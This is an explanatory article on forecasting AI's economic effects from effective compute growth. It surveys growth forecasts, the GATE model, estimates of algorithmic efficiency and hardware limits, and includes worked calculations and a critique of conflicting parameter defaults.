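# Forecasting the macroeconomic effects of AI from growth in effective compute

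## What the forecast connects and why it is attempted

Some forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy start with estimates of what today's AI tools save on particular kinds of work. Others start with the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power behind AI systems adjusted for better algorithms, and use that growth as an input to a model of economic growth.

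Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, combines the share of tasks that AI affects with the average cost saving on each. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his result as US gross domestic product (GDP) 1.1 to 1.6 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast this with the view that AI could plausibly drive world growth above 30 per cent a year. Ten years of growth at 30 per cent would make the world economy almost fourteen times as large.

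Economists who write about the higher figure call it explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 per cent of its highest previous level, so that a recovery from a crash does not count. They give about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century.

### The spread of published forecasts

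Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025 and restated each as extra growth per year. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, comes to 0.15, the International Monetary Fund to 0.2 for Europe, and Goldman Sachs to 1.5. Twelve of the fourteen fall below 3 points. The other two entries are 18 points for the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 for GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI. These two are also the ones that tie automation to computing power.

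The figures in the column measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.07 refers to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, while Goldman Sachs forecasts labour productivity and GATE forecasts gross world product. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent is the total growth rate, and it is conditional on full automation within twenty years. Cunningham records that Ege Erdil, one of GATE's builders, does not personally expect growth in the United States to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. The twelve low forecasts are not all independent. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank paper both reuse Acemoglu's framework, and the Bank for International Settlements takes its productivity assumption partly from Goldman Sachs.

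Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0 per cent from government agencies and private forecasters. The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the team's summary of the survey. Experts' growth forecast under it rose to only around 4 per cent. Many experts therefore do not expect explosive growth even if AI becomes very capable. The dispute must be partly about how capability translates into output, as well as how fast AI will improve.

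The main reason to write the whole argument down as a model is that stating each step separately lets a critic accept the path of AI capability and reject the economics, or the reverse. There is also some demand for such forecasts. Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) lists recurring conversations from The Curve, a 2025 conference. The list starts with the need for more forecasts of economic impacts, and also includes the need for more theory of AI capabilities, better metrics of them, and bottom-up models of their growth.

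### Five links in a loop

The compute-based method joins five relations:

1. Spending buys computing power.
2. Computing power and better algorithms together give AI systems their capability.
3. Capability allows AI to take over tasks that people now perform.
4. Automated tasks raise the economy's output.
5. Higher output funds more spending on computing power, and the loop starts again.

Computing power, or compute, is a convenient starting point because engineers can count it. They measure its use in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Developers use compute for training, which creates a model once, and for inference, which runs the model each time somebody uses it. Training compute mainly determines what a system can do, while inference compute mainly determines how much of that work it can do at once. Economists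 therefore speak of digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of inference compute that matches one person's output on a given task.

A raw count of FLOP misses half of the progress, since researchers also find algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute includes both:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP needed with base-year algorithms to match what one FLOP achieves today. If developers train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms have improved tenfold since the base year, the training run amounts to 10²⁶ effective FLOP. A run with the old algorithms would have had to be ten times larger to achieve the same result.

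The economic half of the chain uses the task as its unit of work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks. For example, the US government's occupational database lists "teach theories of economics" as one task of an economist, but Korinek and Suh break it into planning a lecture, recalling theories, preparing slides, decoding a student's question, grading problem sets and so on. They rank these tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. As available compute grows, machines can perform higher-ranked tasks that only people could do before.

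From tasks the forecaster goes to output by way of a production function, a formula that gives the output an economy obtains from its inputs. A common version is

$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and *A* is total factor productivity. The exponents sum to one, so twice the labour and twice the capital give exactly twice the output. Economists call this constant returns to scale.

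AI's effect on GDP depends as much on how tasks combine as on how many of them AI performs. Two tasks are complements when more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A restaurant that automates its kitchen, for example, can still serve only as many guests as its waiters can handle. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy of complements as one of weak links, in which the scarcest tasks limit GDP. They connect this to the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors' share grows. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Much of the case against explosive growth rests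 on this Baumol effect.

The last piece of vocabulary concerns research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces growth, but discoveries get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

where *I* is research input. The term $A^{-\phi}$ makes each further percentage of progress harder than the one before. Progress can hold steady only if research input keeps growing, and the ratio λ/φ gives the exchange rate between the two. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the US economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). At that value, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year needs research input to grow by about 3 per cent a year. The same kind of equation can describe progress in chips and in algorithms, with different values.

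### Why growth can accelerate

In ordinary growth models, an economy can get more machines by saving and investing, but it cannot get more people that way. AI that substitutes for workers would change this. A small example with invented numbers shows how much difference that makes.

An example economy has the production function above, 100 units each of labour and capital, and output of 100. It invests a fifth of its output every year, nothing wears out, and a unit of capital costs one unit of output. In the first case, investment can buy only capital. In the second, it can also buy digital workers at the same price as capital, and the economy splits its investment equally between the two. In the third, productivity also rises by 0.32 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the two inputs, because a larger economy does more research.

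| What investment can increase | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5.6% | 2.6% | 145 |
| Capital and labour | 10.0% | 10.0% | 259 |
| Capital, labour and productivity | 13.4% | 18.4% | 429 |

If only capital accumulates, growth slows, because each new machine has fewer people to work with. If labour can accumulate too, the two inputs stay in proportion and growth continues at a faster but constant rate. Growth accelerates once research is included, because more output allows more inputs, more inputs produce more ideas, and those ideas make all the inputs more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this happens even when inputs alone have somewhat diminishing returns. With research returns of 0.32, growth accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in all inputs raises output by more than 0.68 per cent.

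They also put real prices into the version without research. In their calculation one dollar of hardware delivers about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. They use a best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the human brain, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a digital worker whose software matched the brain's efficiency would cost about $15,000. Growth passes 30 per cent a year in their model when that cost is no higher than

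$$s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. A saving rate of 20 per cent, which is normal by Western historical standards, just meets the condition.

The result is sensitive to how much compute the software needs. The economy would have to save about a third of its output if the software needed twice as much compute as the brain, and all of it if the software needed ten times as much. However, the calculation assumes constant hardware prices and no technological progress, and cheaper chips would make the condition easier to meet each year. It also assumes that AI can substitute for the average worker in every task. Aghion and colleagues find that when tasks are complements and people must still perform some of them, scarce human labour limits growth and growth rates do not explode. There is little dispute about the arithmetic of labour that can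 be accumulated. It is much harder to judge whether and when AI will come close enough to a full substitute, and the forecast needs a theory of capability to do so.

### Where the models come from

The two halves of the chain developed separately. On the engineering side, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asked when AI might have an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which labelled it a work in progress and not an institutional view. As Epoch AI explains it, her method treats compute as the key bottleneck, which turns a vague question about dates into one about a quantity of FLOP. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then compared this with what somebody could afford in each future year. The economy played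 almost no part beyond limiting spending. On the economic side, Robin Hanson had already put machine intelligence into a standard growth model in 2001 and obtained growth on the order of 40 per cent a year, close to the rate at which computing capacity improved. Aghion and colleagues treated AI as the latest stage of an automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. Their model therefore has to account for the fairly steady growth of the twentieth century, when machines took over task after task. They show that this can happen if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and the tasks are complements. But their model takes the pace of automation as given, and they write that economists do not know enough to specify it.

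Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) linked growth in effective compute to its economic effects. It kept Cotra's idea of a training requirement, replaced her fixed trends in hardware and algorithms with a semi-endogenous model of research, and let AI that can perform only some tasks speed up work on later systems. A year later, Korinek and Suh published a simpler model, in which the frontier of automation advances at a preset rate, as in Moore's Law (the doubling of chip performance about every two years). This lets them study output and wages in detail. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, has the most complete version of the feedback loop between AI and the economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into output, part of which is reinvested in the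 first module.

GATE describes itself as an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. The best-known example is William Nordhaus's DICE model, in which production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. Neither a climate model nor an economic model could capture that loop alone, so Nordhaus joined simplified versions of the two. GATE does the same with AI engineering and growth theory. Both models also use a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources to maximise welfare over time. In DICE the planner weighs consumption today against the cost of cutting emissions, while in GATE the planner weighs it against investment in chips, research and ordinary capital. The feedback in DICE reduces output through climate damage, but in GATE automation raises output, so an error in one of GATE's early links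 can grow with each pass through the loop.

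## Measuring effective compute

A model with a loop of this kind needs a starting value for effective compute and a rate at which it grows. Forecasters build both from three factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

The first two factors together give physical compute. *GATE* uses *H* for the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware delivers and *S* for algorithmic efficiency, so one effective FLOP per year costs 1/(*H* × *S*) dollars. It bases *H* on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. An H100 cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, which comes to 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. Large installations cost more per FLOP because they also need cooling, power supply, fast connections between chips and specialised staff.

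*AI accelerating AI progress*, a slide deck that draws on Epoch AI's data, reports that over a decade, spending on the largest training runs grew about 3x a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5x a year. FLOP per dollar, the factor closest to Moore's Law, grew slowest, at 1.3x a year. Together, the three factors increased effective compute roughly 10x a year.

Better algorithms also raise effective compute faster than better chips do, because a new algorithm makes every installed chip more useful, while a new chip design improves only the chips companies buy afterwards. GATE assumes that about 30 per cent of computing hardware drops out of use each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the remaining 70 per cent provides 2.1 times as much effective FLOP as the original stock did, even if nobody buys new chips.

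### Training runs, companies and the world's stock

Forecasts apply the term "effective compute" to quantities that differ in size, units and growth rate. One is the largest training run, measured as the total FLOP used to train a single model. Another is one company's compute capacity, in FLOP per year, which the company divides among training, experiments and serving customers. A third is the world's stock, which is the combined capacity of all companies. The largest run mainly determines which tasks AI can perform, and the stock limits how many digital workers can perform them.

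A training run can use a small fraction of the compute available. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on 100,000 chips at GATE's price, which gives it a peak capacity of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. It uses a quarter of the chips for a three-month training run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. (Apart from the price, these numbers are invented.) The run uses 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one fortieth of the year's capacity. The company could make its next run four times larger by using all its chips, without any change in its own capacity or the world's stock. A forecaster who mistook this fourfold growth for growth in the stock would predict far too many digital workers. GATE avoids this error by tracking the largest run and the stock as separate variables. Its planner decides how much of the stock to use for training at each point in time.

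Published comparisons between companies usually cover total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the US developer Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by an even wider margin. Neither comparison shows the size of any one model's training run.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

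Spending records do not show algorithmic efficiency, so researchers estimate it by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much training compute models needed to reach it in different years. If a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 10²³ FLOP two years later, efficiency rose tenfold, or about 3.2x a year.

Most forecasting models have used an estimate of about 3x a year for algorithmic progress. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates the result as a halving of the required compute every eight months, or a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a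 large body of text. It may be too high, because models with more compute tend to come from developers with better algorithms, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for such biases could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, create another difficulty. Models soon reach the top score, so few tests can compare models many years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The team then related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

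$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, the team compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

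$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Dividing by *k* makes this estimate sensitive to its value. With the value from Llama 2 alone, the gain is 4x a year, and with Llama 3.1 it is 20x. The full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. When the team followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to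 reach a given level falls by 16x a year on the median line and by almost 60x a year on a weighted average. The author expects 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

Catch-up progress measures how little compute a developer needs to reproduce something another developer has already achieved. The follower knows the goal is attainable and can often learn how the leader reached it. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates can be much higher than the rate of progress at the frontier. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 60x catch-up figure to forecast when AI will first perform a new task.

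The catch-up figure is also uncertain. Estimates for different capability levels range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. The critic also at first attributed the result to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew that claim and agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

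*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post giving its author's own views, reviews estimates of pre-training progress with error bars ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. The author's best guess, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year at the frontier, but does not establish whether it is 3x, 6x or 10x.

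### From the estimate to the projection

Suppose that physical compute in the largest training run grows 5x a year, a little faster than the 4.1x that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The table combines this growth rate with the older estimate of 3x, the central Rosetta Stone estimate of 6x, and the two ends of the Rosetta Stone range.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over five years | Years until a millionfold increase |
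|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 3,125x | 8.6 |
| 3x | 15x | 760,000x | 5.1 |
| 6x | 30x | 24 million x | 4.1 |
| 50x | 250x | 980 billion x | 2.5 |

A forecaster who uses 6x projects 32 times as much effective compute after five years as one who uses 3x, but expects an ability that requires a million times more effective compute than today's largest run only one year earlier. At the two ends of the range, the expected dates are six years apart. This difference comes entirely from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, since all four rows assume the same growth in physical compute.

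### Do the gains depend on scale?

The table multiplies two growth rates as if neither affected the other. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by removing improvements from a small language model, one at a time and then together, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. The improvements they tested this way gave a combined gain of less than 10x, a tiny fraction of the 22,000x that Ho's 2024 paper found.

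In a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period may have been as little as 20x.

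If this is right, algorithmic efficiency depends on compute, and some of the progress that researchers credited to new ideas came from larger budgets. A forecast that has algorithms still improving at 3x a year after spending on compute levels off would then be too optimistic, because part of that 3x came from growth in spending.

The choice of base year also starts to matter. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each input. As training budgets grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

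These results warrant caution. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than any commercial model, and the comparison with 2023 extends the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test better training data, and the study covers no innovations after 2023. Epoch AI's newsletter post adds that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so larger budgets cannot explain the improvement. Its author suspects that better data explains more of it. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for dependence on scale, so they assumed none. The LSTM comparison is persuasive about the past decade, but much less is known about the methods developers use now.

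### Trading training for inference

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by giving it more compute each time somebody uses it. The model can then work through more intermediate steps, or produce many answers and select the best. GATE represents this with an exchange rate:

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

$C_T$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $\iota$ is the multiple by which inference compute increases, and $C_{T+\iota}$ is the size of the training run that would have given the same capability. A higher *m* makes inference a poorer substitute for training. GATE's builders work through a case with a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 100 times the usual inference and *m* = 2:

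$$10^{30} \times 100^{1/2} = 10^{31}$$

If *m* = 2, 100 times more inference compute is worth 10 times more training compute, and if *m* = 1, it is worth 100 times more. GATE takes its range of 1 to 2 for *m* from work that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023, before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1.

Most individual techniques for trading between training and inference compute can shift only one or two orders of magnitude, and combining techniques rarely shifts more than a few. Tasks that are still too hard with the extra inference require a larger training run. The extra inference compute is also needed every time the model is used, so a digital worker that needs 100 times more inference uses as much compute as 100 ordinary ones. GATE therefore lets the planner use extra inference compute only on tasks that need it.

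### Objections to a single number

Effective compute counts a reduction in the compute needed for an old task in the same way as progress towards a new one. Epoch AI's newsletter post gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency did not enable a model to do anything that BERT could not. The GATE paper acknowledges the problem and says that researchers do not understand the relation between the two kinds of progress well enough to model them separately.

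A related difficulty is that GATE applies one value of *S* to both training and inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of around 3x a year agree by coincidence. Two concern the compute needed to train a model. The third concerns the compute needed to run one, and the essay attributes most of that gain to distillation from larger models into smaller ones. A forecaster who uses 3x for both training and inference could therefore be right about one of them by coincidence.

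Better data reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, so estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include past improvements in data. Epoch AI's newsletter post suggests that these improvements may account for most of the measured progress. GATE has no variable for data, and its builders warn that a shortage of good training data could make their dates for automation too early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* lists data as a separate driver of AI progress alongside compute and algorithmic efficiency. Treating data separately would be more informative for a forecast, since the supply of data may follow a different path from the supply of ideas.

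Reasoning models fit the measure worst. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and the models then use extra inference to work through each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a substantially higher inference cost. An analyst who sees only the training compute and the improved score will attribute the whole gain to better algorithms, although part of it comes from the extra inference, which customers pay for with every use. GATE's exchange rate can represent this inference, but it cannot correct an estimate of *S* that already includes the same gain, so a model that uses both may count the gain twice.

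Missing compute figures make effective compute hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's newsletter post, too little public data exists on post-training compute to establish a trend. Even total training compute is often unknown for the leading closed models, and the MIRI analysis omits o1 for lack of a good estimate. One of the most recent models with a usable figure is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model from September 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The public estimates contain no disclosed figure for the leading models of 2026. Estimating the effective compute of the current frontier therefore requires extrapolating both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

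### The case for using it anyway

GATE defends the index as a simplification that works. Scaling laws, which are simple formulas fitted to training results, predict a language model's performance very well from its size and the amount of training data, and these two quantities largely determine its training compute. GATE also cites a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of computer vision systems. At the pace of Moore's Law, hardware would close that gap in about forty years, and computer vision did approach human performance around 2016. One successful forecast, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence, but the scaling laws are much stronger evidence. GATE concludes that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software.

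In the Rosetta Stone data, a single number for each model's capability explains on average 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But some scores differ from what that number predicts. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

Part of the close relation between effective compute and capability, however, is true by construction. In the Rosetta Stone equation, *b* is whatever capability remains after accounting for physical compute. Converting *b* into FLOP and adding it back gives

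$$\ln(\text{effective compute}) = \frac{C - b_0}{k}$$

where *b*₀ is the quality of algorithms in the base year. Past effective compute, measured in this way, is the capability score on a different scale, and it would match capability perfectly even if algorithms had improved in random jumps. The claim that can fail is about the future. It requires physical compute to keep its effect on capability, and *b* to keep rising at a rate that somebody can predict.

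## Projecting effective compute forward

A forecaster can project effective compute from its starting value either by extending past growth rates or by modeling better chips and algorithms as products of research. In the second approach, how fast they improve depends on research spending and on how hard further progress has become.

### Extending past trends

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, extends trends in the supply of AI chips. Chip efficiency has improved 1.35x a year, and Dean expects chip production to grow 1.65x a year. Together these would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean also expects the leading company's share of the stock to grow 1.5x a year, so its compute would grow 3.4x a year.

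Dean bases his production figure on the suppliers. He estimates that output of advanced packaging (the step that connects processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory could each double every year, but newer designs are harder to make, so he lowers the rate to 1.65x. Silicon wafers are plentiful until 2027, but after that he expects them to limit production growth to about 1.25x a year. If he is right, a forecaster who carried 1.65x forward from 2027 to 2035 would overestimate chip production in 2035 by a factor of nine.

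So far, growth seems to have been faster than Dean expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3x a year. Over three years that would be a 36-fold increase, compared with 11-fold at Dean's rate.

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only until it uses as large a fraction of that stock as developers can spare. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), which introduced the Full Takeoff Model, includes a simple calculation in which effective compute in the largest run at first grows about 5x a year, then slows to 2.5x a year once the fraction stops rising. At these rates, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

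### Progress as the product of research

GATE applies the semi-endogenous research equation to hardware efficiency, *H*:

$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt} = \theta_H\,H^{-\phi_H}\,I_H^{\lambda_H}$$

Here $I_H$ is yearly spending on hardware research, and the exponent $\lambda_H$ determines how much faster progress becomes when spending rises. The exponent is below one because suddenly doubling the budget produces fewer than twice as many useful ideas. As before, $\phi_H$ makes each further gain harder. The constant $\theta_H$ is set so that the starting growth rate matches the historical record. Algorithmic efficiency *S* follows the same equation with its own values.

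The evidence behind these values is indirect. GATE's value for $\lambda_H$ is based on a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. The study gave a value of 0.4 for researchers' labour. GATE assumes that 1 per cent more money buys only 0.35 per cent more labour, which reduces the value to 0.14. The value for $\phi_H$ is 0.0769, which is 0.4 divided by Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research, about 5.2, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. The returns to money are lower than the returns to labour, at 0.14/0.0769, or 1.8.

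They put starting research spending at $100 billion a year. This comes from the budget of Intel, the largest spender, and an assumption about how quickly budgets decline across the next hundred companies. With *H* at 10¹⁸ and growth at 27.5 per cent a year, $\theta_H$ must be 0.192:

$$0.192 \times (10^{18})^{-0.0769} \times (10^{11})^{0.14} \approx 0.275$$

Doubling research spending multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by $2^{0.14}$, raising it from 27.5 to 30.3 per cent a year. Doubling efficiency itself multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.0769}$, lowering it from 27.5 to 26.1 per cent. Research spending therefore has to rise by about 15 per cent a year to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

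Algorithmic progress slows much faster. GATE sets $\phi_S$ at 0.32, based on returns of about 1.25 in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Efficiency initially grows at 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously, a rate that doubles it in a year. This is slower than the 3x a year that most forecasting models use. After one doubling, growth falls to 56 per cent unless research spending rises. Keeping growth at 70 per cent would require spending to grow almost fivefold every year.

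The table applies these values over ten years, without any upper limit on efficiency.

| Assumption | Gain in hardware efficiency | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting growth rates continue | 16x | 1,100x | 17,000x |
| Research equation, spending doubles every two years | 23x | 69x | 1,600x |
| Research equation, constant spending | 12x | 39x | 480x |

Hardware can exceed its trend if spending grows quickly, but algorithmic efficiency falls far below its own trend in both cases. The choice of method matters much less over two years. With constant spending, the equation gives a 3.2x gain in algorithmic efficiency, compared with 4.1x on the trend, so extending the trend is reasonable for a short forecast. A longer forecast requires assumptions about research spending, which GATE's planner chooses along with all other investment, and about parameters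 that come largely from a chess program.

### GATE's conflicting software defaults

GATE's appendix gives two different values for each of three software parameters, so anyone who wants to reproduce its results has to decide which to use.

| Parameter | Value in the text | Value in the parameter table |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of research spending, $\lambda_S$ | 0.14 | 0.0625 |
| Maximum algorithmic efficiency | 10⁵ | 10⁴ |
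| Starting research spending per year | $10 billion | $5 billion |

$\lambda_S$ should almost certainly be 0.14. The parameter table gives a default of 0.0625, which is outside its own permitted range of 0.14 to 1. The corresponding hardware parameter has a default of 0.14 and a range of 0.0625 to 1, which suggests that someone swapped the two defaults. GATE also uses 0.14 and $5 billion to calculate its $\theta_S$ of 0.0307. With that $\theta_S$, a $\lambda_S$ of 0.0625 would make algorithmic efficiency initially grow by 12 per cent a year instead of 70 per cent. The spending figure should be $5 billion, not the $10 billion in the heading, because the text below the heading multiplies 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each.

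It is less clear which maximum is right. Epoch AI's online documentation does not settle the question, because it describes the parameters without giving their values and refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind them. Epoch AI also warns there that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative results.

### Limits on efficiency, chips and power

GATE slows progress as efficiency approaches its maximum. It multiplies the growth rate by

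$$\Lambda = \frac{\log H_{\max} - \log H}{\log H_{\max} - \log H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting efficiency. This is the fraction of the possible orders of magnitude that remains. The default maximum for hardware is 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the start. After a tenfold improvement, four fifths of the distance remains. With constant research spending, growth will have fallen from 27.5 to 23 per cent because progress is harder, and the limit reduces it further to 18 per cent.

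GATE's hardware maximum assumes very cheap electricity and relies on an estimate of the most computation that chips of the current type could ever perform per joule. The calculation uses 4-bit arithmetic, although GATE's starting figure for the H100 is for more precise 16-bit arithmetic. Using GATE's own 16-bit estimate would make the maximum about ten times lower, which is still within GATE's stated range.

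There is no comparable physical calculation for algorithms. GATE considers a comparison with the human brain, which suggests room for twelve more orders of magnitude of improvement, and one with image recognition, which suggests ten. It uses a more cautious default because algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. Whether the maximum is 10⁴ or 10⁵ matters little at first. With constant research spending, the ten-year gain in algorithmic efficiency is 24x with the lower maximum and 26x with the higher one, compared with 39x without any maximum.

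The next brake is the cost of expanding quickly. If *z* is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE makes buyers pay this multiple of the normal price:

$$\frac{(1 + az)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a z}$$

The default for *a* is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent χ is 4 because GATE's builders expected chip supply to be harder to expand than ordinary capital. At these values, adding 30 per cent to the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price.

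These costs look extreme, but they give a reasonable growth rate when combined with GATE's starting values. With spending of $200 billion a year and a stock of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the stock grows about 2.7x a year, which is between Dean's projection and Epoch AI's more recent estimate. However, that spending buys only as many chips as about $13 billion would at the normal price. GATE cites estimates of 10²⁹ FLOP a year or more for the world's total stock and reduces them because AI cannot use all of it. With a stock of 10²⁹, the same spending would make the stock grow only about 1.24x a year, so the result depends heavily on this rough adjustment.

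Some of the new chips only replace old ones. GATE's depreciation rate of 30 per cent a year comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Effective compute then grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = \text{growth of } S - 0.30 + \frac{\text{new effective compute}}{C}$$

Algorithmic progress has its own term because it applies to the whole installed stock, while better hardware enters only through the last term.

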